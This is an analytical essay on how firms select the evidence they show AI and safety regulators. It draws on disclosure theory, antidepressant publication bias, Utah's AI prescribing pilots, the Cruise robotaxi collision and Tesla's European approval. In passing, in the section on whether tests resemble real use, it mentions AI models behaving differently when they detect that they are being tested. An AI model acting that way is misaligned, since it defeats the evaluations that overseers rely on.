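Smith teaches the argument with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and it works the same way for the safety of AI systems. Suppose firms' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm wants the regulator to think well of its system.

1. At first, only firms scoring above 90 publish. The silent firms average 45, so the regulator assumes that a silent firm scores 45.
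2. Firms scoring between 45 and 90 now look worse than they are, so they publish too.
3. The remaining silent firms average 22.5, which gives those scoring between 22.5 and 45 a reason to publish.
4. The process continues until only firms with the lowest possible score have nothing to gain from publishing.

If a regulator can detect that a firm is withholding something, its best response is to assume the worst, and the firm's best response to that is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this conclusion and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as an example. He also considered a decision-maker who can absorb only a few of many pieces of evidence. The firm then presents the most favourable few, much as it would at a showcase with a fixed number of slots.

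The argument holds only if the regulator knows that the evidence exists. Milgrom mentioned that this condition might fail, but did not explore it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered a theory of why managers stay silent even when disclosure would not harm the business itself. In the version that economists now use, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can hide it by pretending to have no information either.

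An example with 100 firms shows how this stops the unravelling. Of these, 25 have never tested their systems, and the other 75 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The untested systems are just as good on average, so their expected score is 50. If every tested firm that scored below 33 stays silent, the regulator faces 50 silent firms, of which 25 are untested and 25 are hiding scores that average about 17. Its best estimate for any silent firm is the average of 50 and 17, or about 33. A firm that scored 20 gains by staying silent and one that scored 40 gains by publishing, so no firm has a reason to change.

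Firms can hide more bad results when more of the other firms have no results to show. If just one firm in 100 were untested, tested firms would stay silent only if they scored below about 9. Many AI projects never undergo a formal evaluation, so a firm that stays silent about a bad pilot looks like the many firms that have no results.

Silence can also have causes other than failure. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), an AI laboratory that warns about a dangerous capability also reveals its progress, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose, so they withhold warnings more often. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines lack of evidence and disclosure costs as explanations for silence by treating a firm with no evidence as one for which disclosure is infinitely costly. Managers'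 earnings forecasts in the study contained a substantial amount of bad news, so the prediction that firms disclose only good news is too strong.

Unravelling is often incomplete in practice. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites food labelling, where makers of healthier products tend to disclose voluntarily but makers of less healthy ones often do not. It adds that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations. An official who has never heard of an abandoned pilot cannot infer anything from a firm's silence about it. Experiments can test whether officials who do know about such a pilot draw the right conclusion.

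### What antidepressant trials show

Researchers can rarely measure how strongly firms select, because nobody has a full list of cases. Antidepressants are an exception. Drug companies seeking US approval must give the FDA the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, but they have had much more freedom over what they publish in medical journals. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

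According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, companies published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA regarded as positive. Of the 36 that the FDA regarded as negative or questionable, companies left 22 unpublished, published 11 in articles that conveyed a positive result, and published only three as unfavourable. A doctor who read every article would have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51 (94 per cent), whereas the FDA regarded 38 of all 74 trials (51 per cent) as positive.

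The correction formula accounts for missing cases, but not for cases that somebody has described wrongly. Companies published 97 per cent of the positive trials and 39 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 0.4. A reader who knew that ratio could have recovered the true odds exactly if every article had reported its result as the FDA saw it, but articles presented 11 of the unfavourable trials as positive.

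The published trials also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers measure an antidepressant's effect as the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. The effect was roughly 0.41 in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's data, which makes the published effect 32 per cent larger. Selective publication had therefore exaggerated a real benefit.

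The exaggeration varied widely between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, and the effect of nefazodone was 41 per cent smaller. The share of trials per drug with unpublished results ranged from none to two-thirds. If AI firms differ as much in their candour, a regulator that applies one correction to all of them will be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

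By the time newer antidepressants reached the market, researchers had to register trials, and a 2007 US law required them to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four such drugs. Journals reported 47 per cent of the unfavourable trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs (a figure slightly higher than the 2008 counts imply). The amount by which journals exaggerated the drugs' effect fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05.

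This is encouraging evidence for registration, but the new rules may not explain all of the improvement. The newer trials were about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished, and four drugs are a small sample. Selective publication also continued for one of the four, vilazodone: both of its positive trials appeared in journals, but none of its five negative ones did.

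### Registering pilots and drawing cases at random

A regulator could set up a similar register for AI pilots. Before each pilot, the firm would file a short entry naming the system, its task, the customers affected, the expected end date and the main measure of success. When the pilot ended, the firm would report the result on that measure, even if it had withdrawn the system early. The regulator would then closely examine a random sample of the pilots.

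When firms register pilots in advance, the regulator knows the total number of pilots, not just how many were reported. A firm can no longer withhold a result by pretending that it never ran the pilot, as it could in Dye's theory, and the regulator knows which firm to ask about a missing result.

Firms should name the measure in advance because they can otherwise change it later. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials and found ten with negative results that were published as positive. Researchers had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could discover the changes only because the FDA held the original plans and results.

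Firms also need to report each pilot's result separately. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 32 of the 74 older trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 appeared in articles that combined several trials. Those articles rarely showed whether the drug had beaten a placebo in each trial. An AI firm could similarly report that its ten pilots saved customers money on average and leave out that two of them did harm.

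Firms need to report withdrawn pilots because the worst pilots are likely to end early. A firm may withdraw a pilot for a harmless reason, such as a budget change, so the report should give the reason. Otherwise the regulator might treat every withdrawn pilot as a failure and overestimate the danger.

Random selection solves the problem of the unknown nomination ratio because firms do not choose which cases the regulator examines. In the invented example, 19 of the 59 deployments that firms did not nominate had failed. If the regulator drew ten of the 59 at random, it would find about three failures on average and almost certainly at least one. It could then estimate the failure rate among the unseen cases and combine it with what the firms had shown. Without a register, the regulator would have no list to draw from, although it could still estimate the number of unseen incidents by comparing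 two incomplete lists.

Singh and colleagues propose a comparable rule for Chatbot Arena. The site would permanently publish the score of every variant a developer submits and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

Firms could still get round a register by experimenting informally and registering only the pilots they expected to succeed. The duty to register should therefore begin at an event that is hard to disguise, such as the first use of a system on real customers. AI pilots are also harder to compare with one another than drug trials are. Antidepressant trials measure similar symptoms against a placebo, whereas one AI pilot may measure complaints and another the time saved. A firm may also update its system halfway through a pilot.

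### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put some of these ideas into practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets selected companies use AI for work that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals, if they accept agreed checks. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health that began on 5 October. Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

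Two other pilots, which cover renewals of existing prescriptions, follow a similar pattern. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests handled by Legion Health's AI before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. Agreement between the physician and the AI must exceed 98 per cent, which allows at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000 requests, which a physician reviews afterwards, agreement must exceed 99 per cent. Reviews of monthly random samples follow. The company must also report each month how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients.

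Doctronic runs the other renewal pilot. When Utah approved it, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The pilot lets others check that figure, because a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

These arrangements are far more informative than a showcase because the company cannot choose which early patients a physician reviews. If physicians found no errors among Nolla's first 100 patients, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was no higher than about 3 per cent. With no errors among 500, that limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent, provided that the AI did not change and the later patients resembled the earlier ones.

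The later checks are only as good as their sampling. Utah specifies random samples for Legion, but Becker's mentions only a weekly sample for Nolla. If the company chose those cases, the selection effect would return just as supervision became lighter. A physician's agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may be inclined to accept it, and both may be wrong. Legion's duty to report complaints and harm is a useful second check.

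As with the FCA's Live Testing, regulators would learn little, even from perfect results, about the tools that companies had tried and abandoned before applying. A register would also have to cover those tools.

### The cost to firms

Utah can require checks in return for permission to let an AI prescribe, which companies could not do otherwise. The FDA has similar leverage over drug companies. The FCA has less, because most financial firms can use AI without asking it first. It could still require registration for entry to its own programmes, where it already knows who has applied. This would add little burden, since participants already have to describe their plans.

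A register of every pilot in an industry would be much more expensive. A large bank may run dozens of small trials a year, and a startup may have nobody to handle the paperwork. Firms would also worry that supervisors would punish them for failures they reported, or that rivals would learn their plans.

Confidentiality would ease some of these fears. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a warning prompts a rival to speed up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers assessors working inside AI companies, expects developers to be more willing to take part if the findings stay private, but outsiders then cannot judge the review or press the company to act. It describes a compromise in which assessors publish the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates, but keep the findings confidential.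 A pilot register could work the same way, and the regulator could also publish the total numbers of successes, failures and withdrawals, so that outsiders could see how common each outcome was without learning any firm's secrets.

Some firms would probably still stay out of a voluntary register, and the effect would depend on which ones. Suppose the firms behind 30 sound deployments and three failed ones in the invented industry agreed to register everything. The regulator would see 33 cases, fewer than the 41 it received as nominations, and a failure rate of 9 per cent. That is still too low, but much closer to the true rate than the 2.4 per cent among the nominations. If only firms certain of success signed up, the regulator would see no failures and might trust the result more because it came from a register.

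Voluntary showcases would remain useful alongside a register. A firm that has found a good way to catch its AI's mistakes can teach it to others, who can use it without knowing how many firms have failed. The case for compulsory registration is stronger for uses of AI that can seriously injure people or ruin them financially, because firms have most reason to hide those failures. The regulator could keep the cost down by asking every firm for a page about each pilot and closely examining only a few chosen at random.

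## How to judge a single demonstration

An official who has watched one product work has no sample to correct, but can still ask how the firm prepared the event and whether it could have ended differently. Sociologists of science distinguish between an experiment, whose outcome is unknown to the people running it, and a display, which its organizers have prepared to succeed.

An audience may be unable to tell an experiment from a rehearsed demonstration. The nineteenth-century physicist Michael Faraday worked out new effects in the basement laboratory of the Royal Institution in London, then performed them in the lecture theatre upstairs once he could produce them reliably. His audiences learned something true about nature, but they did not see the failed attempts in the basement.

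### The train and the nuclear flask

The sociologist Harry Collins applied this distinction to two staged crashes in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988). Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board carried spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong steel containers called flasks, and many people feared what an accident might release. In 1984 the board responded by crashing a diesel train head-on into a flask at 100 miles an hour (Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*, 2002). Millions watched on television. The crash wrecked the locomotive, but the flask stayed sealed. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that if people doubted the flasks after this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

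The environmental group Greenpeace did doubt them. In Collins's account, it objected to choices the board had made before the train moved, including the type of flask, the type of locomotive and the way the flask lay on the track. Critics also argued that worse accidents were possible, such as a flask hitting the solid abutment of a bridge.

That objection holds even though few accidents look worse than a train at full speed. The front of a locomotive crumples, which absorbs much of the energy. International rules for such flasks require a drop of nine metres onto a surface that does not give way. The flask lands at only about 30 miles an hour, but it has to absorb nearly all the energy itself. The board's engineers had already done drop tests and had good reason to expect the flask to survive the train, so the crash was much closer to a display than to an experiment.

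The crash still showed that one flask of that type, hit in that way, stayed sealed, which refuted anyone who believed that a high-speed collision was bound to burst it. Marshall's claim was much broader, covering other flasks and other accidents. Engineers who knew how the board had set up the crash could argue about how far the result extended, but the board had staged it for television viewers, who didn't know enough about the setup to join that argument.

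In the Controlled Impact Demonstration of December 1984, two US agencies flew an empty Boeing 720 by remote control into the Californian desert to test a fuel additive that was supposed to prevent a fireball. The aircraft came down askew, struck obstacles on the ground and burst into flames in front of the cameras. Supporters of the additive replied that the crash had not gone as planned and that the fire would have been worse with ordinary fuel. A public failure therefore needs as much interpretation as a public success, but nobody could say that the organisers had fixed the result.

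### Whether a test resembles real use

Regulators can learn about real use from an experiment, even an honest one, only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter. Trevor Pinch, who wrote about the flask crash with Collins, made this point in a 1993 article on the sociology of testing. When engineers use a test to predict how a technology will work in practice, they have to judge that the test is similar to actual use. An opponent can always point to a difference, and the test result cannot settle whether that difference is important.

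*When the Chick Hits the Fan*, John Downer's 2007 study of jet engines, describes how engineers check that an engine can survive a collision with birds by firing dead birds into it while it runs. Specialists disagree about how many birds to use, how heavy they should be and how closely a dead bird fired from a gun resembles a flock in flight. Regulators want a standard test so they can compare engines, but the more they standardise it, the less it resembles the untidy accidents that happen in service.

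AI demonstrations have the same problem. A bank can test a chatbot on the same 500 well-written questions every month and compare the results, but its customers make spelling mistakes, leave out facts and change the subject. Unlike jet engines, some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Seven questions to ask

An official can turn these arguments into questions for the firm, most of which take only a few minutes to answer.

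1. Who chose the system, the inputs and the conditions? Each choice gives the firm a chance to avoid a weakness, so the official should also ask which alternatives it rejected.
2. Could the system have failed in view? A live run can fail and an edited recording cannot. The firm should say beforehand what would count as failure.
3. How many earlier attempts were there? Rehearsals and abandoned versions both count.
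4. Is this the version that the firm will deploy? It may be showing a research model that is too expensive to sell, or it may update the product the following week.
5. May officials supply their own inputs? A firm cannot rehearse a task it has not seen. At OpenAI's meeting in Washington, an official could have replaced Einstein with an obscure county judge.
6. Can anyone repeat it? Another regulator or a university should be able to run the same test and get a similar result. AI models often respond differently to the same request, so repetition also reveals how much the results vary.
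7. What happened just before and just after the part shown? An employee may have corrected the data beforehand, or the system may have made a serious mistake a few seconds later.

A firm may have a good reason for an unhelpful answer, such as being unable to let officials enter real customers' records or to give a rival access to its model. An unhelpful answer limits what the official can conclude, but it is not evidence of a fault.

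### The Cruise collision

For officials in California in October 2023, the most important question would have been what happened afterwards. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled forward with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over when it should have stayed still.

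A recording of these events that ended at the first stop would show a robotaxi braking after a collision that a human driver had caused, but would leave out the next few seconds, when the robotaxi made the woman's injuries worse.

The following day Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and other officials. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise intended to play the full video at each briefing, but connection problems sometimes prevented it. Cruise describes the video as 45 seconds long and divided into nine panes. The video showed the dragging, but the staff never pointed it out, preferring to let the "video speak for itself".

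The DMV and Cruise gave conflicting accounts of what the officials saw. The DMV said that the footage it watched ended at the first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the full video, or tried to. Both may have been honest, since a video can play to the end on the presenter's computer while it freezes on the viewer's. Even with a good connection, to notice the dragging an official would have had to look at the right one of nine small pictures during the right few seconds, without knowing there was anything to look for.

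Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from a 195-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise and GM commissioned it. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises their finding that some employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who were to brief the regulators. Those colleagues discovered it while watching the video with state and federal officials.

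Ignorance can explain why the presenters were unprepared, but not why they stayed silent after seeing the video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the report's criticism that Cruise "did not verbally point out these facts" even though transmission problems had kept some officials from seeing them. Cruise also kept sharing incomplete facts and footage. It gave journalists a shortened video because, according to Fortune's account of the report, it was fixated on shifting blame to the Nissan's driver.

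Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise staff intended to mislead regulators in the 3 October briefings. The firm's clients had an obvious interest in that conclusion, so the report is more persuasive where it criticises them. The conclusion also covers only what staff said in those meetings, and it does not rule out intent.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. According to the company's own statement, reprinted by TipRanks, one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at the meeting on the morning after the collision. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

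| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, in a settlement | Withholding information about the collision |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, with prosecution deferred | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

Cruise admitted the conduct in the criminal case. That case concerned a written report, so the admission does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's findings about the meetings, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole episode to a bad internet connection. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Losing the permit was far more costly, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

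An official at one of those briefings could have asked what the car did after the video ended, and requested the file to watch on an office computer. A direct question also makes it harder for a firm to leave something out, because lying to a federal official is a crime in the United States, while failing to volunteer a fact often is not.

### Tesla's drives for European regulators

Tesla gave European officials a far more favourable view of automated driving. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In a November 2025 post quoted by Dataconomy (2025), Tesla said it had demonstrated FSD to regulators from almost every European Union country.

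Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) describes emails in which some officials reacted to seeing Tesla's FSD system drive. A Danish regulator wrote that the cars performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one praised how the system handled traffic around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. Jukka Juhola of Finland's transport agency was less impressed by Tesla's winter demonstrations, and asked whether the company really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 kilometres an hour. According to Alvarez's *Denmark debunks media FSD reports like Reuters'* (2026), Denmark's road authority later rejected reports that it was sceptical of FSD.

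Reuters does not report who arranged the drives in Copenhagen and Paris, who chose the routes or who sat at the wheel. Who sat at the wheel matters because the driver is part of the system. EVMagz reports that when Tesla offers rides to the public, a trained employee supervises from the driver's seat. That employee is likely to notice a developing problem sooner than a customer who has owned the car for a week.

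The system could have failed while people watched, because nobody can control a city's rush-hour traffic. In that respect the drives were closer to an experiment than the flask crash was, but they were short. Suppose FSD made a mistake that required the driver to intervene every 500 kilometres on average. About 96 per cent of 20-kilometre rides would need no intervention, yet an owner who drove 12,000 kilometres a year would have to intervene about twice a month.

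It is also unclear how closely the cars officials rode in matched the ones customers would drive. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, warns that European and American cars run different software and that the two versions of FSD are not comparable. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla nevertheless showed European regulators a slide claiming that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. Researchers objected to the comparison itself, but even a sound American figure would have revealed little about the European product.

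The European version has changed too. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved changes in November that reduced how far the system may exceed the speed limit. Where the limit is 80 kilometres an hour, the maximum fell from 120 to 88. This is probably an improvement, but it makes an official's memory of a ride in 2025 weak evidence about the system now on the road.

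RDW did not rely on rides when it assessed Tesla's FSD. In late 2025 Tesla announced that the agency would approve the system by February 2026. RDW replied that Tesla was due to demonstrate in February that the system met the required standards, and that this schedule was not yet certain. RDW approved FSD on 10 April.

By then the agency had run its own trials. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, using RDW's own equipment, on test tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. RDW's data experts also checked Tesla's statistical analysis. The trials are the best evidence in the case because officials supplied their own inputs.

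The independence of the trials is disputed. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Claims Journal, cites emails in which Tesla tried, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the testing. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) adds that Tesla wanted RDW to accept Tesla's own test reports instead of sending an inspector to witness tests, and that RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. A remote inspector depends on the camera and the connection, as the officials in California did. RDW says that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence.

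An agency can run a thousand tests itself and still make concessions on others. Outsiders would need the test plan and results to judge how much the concessions mattered, but RDW has withheld both, citing commercially sensitive information. "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," its general manager told Reuters. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) attributes the secrecy partly to Tesla.

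The secrecy matters beyond the Netherlands because, according to Claims Journal, other countries' regulators are relying heavily on the Dutch work. The *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a road safety campaign group, says that EU states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December. If most of them defer to RDW, a vote of 27 states could rest largely on one set of tests that few people have seen. But the Finnish agency Traficom (2026) said in June that it was itself assessing the system's safety, "particularly in Finnish conditions".

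Approval has made demonstrations easier to repeat in one way, since anyone with access to a suitable Tesla can now try the system in the countries that allow it. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal. A passenger on a demonstration ride could easily miss such an error, because the car would still drive smoothly.

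After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It also requires monthly reports on the system instead of the usual yearly ones. The road data are far better evidence than a ride around Paris, but they cover only about 600 kilometres per car, and RDW does not explain which incidents it considers relevant. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths for every billion kilometres driven, so ordinary driving over the total distance would lead to about 0.1 deaths on average, and even a system several times as dangerous as an ordinary driver would probably have caused none.

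### What a good demonstration does establish

The drives showed that FSD can cope with dense city traffic at least sometimes. One genuine success proves that a capability exists and refutes an expert who says it does not. Officials who have only read about a technology may badly underestimate it, and a half-hour ride can correct that faster than a report can.

The value of a single demonstration depends on what the regulator is trying to decide. One success under realistic conditions may justify action if the concern is that an AI model could break into a hospital's computers, because an attacker who fails can often try again. But one safe ride is weak evidence that a car is safe, because even a rare failure can kill a pedestrian. Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos to members of Congress could therefore be better evidence for a warning about the model's abilities than a smooth ride is for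 approving a car.

A firm and a regulator can make a demonstration more informative with little extra work. The officials might draw ten tasks at random from a long list of real ones, without telling the firm in advance which they had chosen. The firm would record which version of the system it was running and agree beforehand on what counted as failure, and everyone would watch all ten attempts from beginning to end. Ten successes would rule out a failure rate above about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for tasks like those on the list. This limit is loose, but a prepared demonstration provides no limit. If the system failed a task, the officials could also see whether it gave any warning and whether the firm's staff noticed the mistake.

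## Whether selected evidence changes regulators' beliefs and rules

Critics who say that firms mislead regulators with demonstrations usually claim that firms select the evidence, that officials fail to correct for the selection, and that rules change as a result. Each claim can be true without the next. An official who sees only successes may discount them properly, and one who becomes too optimistic may never affect a rule, because ministers, courts or budgets decide the matter.

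Selection is the easiest of the three to establish because it often results from a programme's entry conditions, as it did in the FCA's showcase and Live Testing. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people correct for such selection.

### Experiments on missing information

In Grossman's theory of disclosure, a sensible buyer treats a seller's silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver then had to act on whatever was revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had received repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted this lack of suspicion accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions. Officials who are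 too trusting may therefore receive less information.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied people who overlook information they are not shown. Volunteers at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. It showed numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule, had to answer questions about it correctly before starting, and earned more for accurate estimates.

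In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. A participant who saw 150 first and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110, but not 50 or 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Anyone who remembered the rule could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, so each had to be 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. Counting both as 70 gives the best estimate:

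(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

The 74 participants who faced this problem gave a median estimate of 120, halfway between the naive answer and the correct one. A comparison group of 38 people saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number and gave a median estimate of 110. Both groups had the same information, so the error came from having to remember what was missing.

Participants differed widely, which the medians don't show. Of the 224 participants across three versions of the experiment, about a third corrected almost perfectly for the missing numbers, while 51 ignored them completely or almost completely. Most of the others corrected in part, and not consistently from one round to the next.

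Enke then investigated why participants neglected the numbers they could not see. When the computer hid numbers at random, leaving no bias to correct, many participants still ignored them. Harder arithmetic increased the neglect, even though the missing numbers were just as easy to work out. A short on-screen reminder to consider the missing numbers reduced the neglect by about half, so many participants could evidently make the correction but had not thought of it. Practice with feedback had no visible benefit, perhaps because participants learned how far off they had been but not why.

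### From volunteers to officials

Officials have several advantages over Enke's volunteers, who spent less than a minute on each task. They can take weeks, consult colleagues and ask the firm for the missing cases. They also know that the firm has something to gain, whereas the computer in Enke's experiment had no motives. Volunteers with better school grades made smaller errors, so officials' training might also help them.

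In other respects officials have a harder task. The volunteers knew exactly how the computer chose the numbers and how many it had left out, whereas officials at a showcase seldom know how the examples were chosen or how many were omitted. A presentation full of technical detail, like the version with harder arithmetic, also takes up attention that officials need to think about the missing cases. Feedback comes slowly in regulation too, so an official who underestimates a risk may find out only years later, or may have changed jobs by then.

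Officials therefore probably also tend to neglect unseen cases, but the experiments are not a reliable guide to how many would make this mistake or how large it would be. The result about reminders is the most useful in practice because a regulator can try them with almost no effort. The regulator could print at the top of every case study who chose the case and how many others the firm had to choose from.

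### What businesses put in public comments

Research on industry's influence over AI policy has concentrated on channels that are easier to observe than private demonstrations. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed 17 experts about the channels through which companies might capture AI policy. Interviews can point to influence that leaves no documents, but they record what experts believe, and 17 interviews cannot establish how often a channel works.

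*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) directly measures one channel, the written comments that anyone can submit when a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests about AI. After removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

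A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten in a university comment of the same length. This does not fit Wagner's theory of information capture, which suggests that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material.

| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length | Research articles cited, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|
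| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No reliable difference |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, many of which represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two groups divide the work, with companies describing their experience and their associations making the legal case.

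Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, which they did in about half of their comments. Most self-citations (55 per cent) came from 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study. These 38 were organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

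Tran and colleagues reasonably conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, but their method makes the kind of capture Wagner described hard to detect. Wagner was concerned about volume, and comparing comments at equal length ignores any advantage companies gain by writing more. Businesses were also the largest group in the data, with 709 comments. Counting citations also misses evidence that has no source to cite, such as a company's description of how its own system performed.

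### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on regulators, partly because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule. They also review older research on US regulation in general. Early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, using more data, found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more effect on final rules.

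Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules complicates that finding. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love interprets as a way to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. An agency's attention to a company's evidence is therefore a weak sign that the company got what it wanted. Even a rule that matches a company's wishes does not prove influence, because officials may have reached the same view independently.

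Findings about comments are also weak evidence about private demonstrations. Rivals and campaign groups can read a company's public comments and answer them before the agency decides, but nobody outside the room can answer a private demonstration. A company that can show officials a working system has less need to cite research, so it could still have strong influence even if its comments cite little. Agencies also invite comments after they have framed a question, whereas a demonstration may help determine which questions they ask.

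### Whether curated evidence hides danger or exaggerates it

In most of the examples so far, firms made their technology look safer or more effective than it was. Failures drive away customers and invite penalties, so firms have good reason to leave them out, as drug companies did with unfavourable antidepressant trials. By this reasoning, curated evidence leads regulators to underestimate risk.

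Others argue that AI developers exaggerate danger. A company that warns officials about its model's alarming abilities also advertises how advanced the model is. If the warning leads to costly rules, a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of promoting fear to obtain regulation that suited it. Anthropic rejected the accusation.

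In such a dispute, it is more useful to ask whether someone independent can test the company's claim than to ask about its motive. Motive cannot settle the dispute, because a warning may be sincere, profitable and correct all at once. The company's incentives are also mixed, since a warning can help rivals, as in Ding's model, and a developer that holds back a dangerous AI model gives up sales.

Campaign groups also select evidence. A group that wants a lawmaker's attention will present the worst harms it can find and leave out the uneventful uses. It can argue that companies rarely publicise their failures, so someone has to look for them, and that one serious injury shows that a safeguard can fail. Both points are fair, but the worst cases don't show how often such failures happen.

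A regulator cannot cancel out these biases by listening to both sides. Suppose firms present 40 successes and campaigners present 20 disasters. The combined failure rate is 33 per cent, but that number depends on how many cases each side had the time and money to prepare, and it would be the same whether the industry had 100 systems or 100,000.

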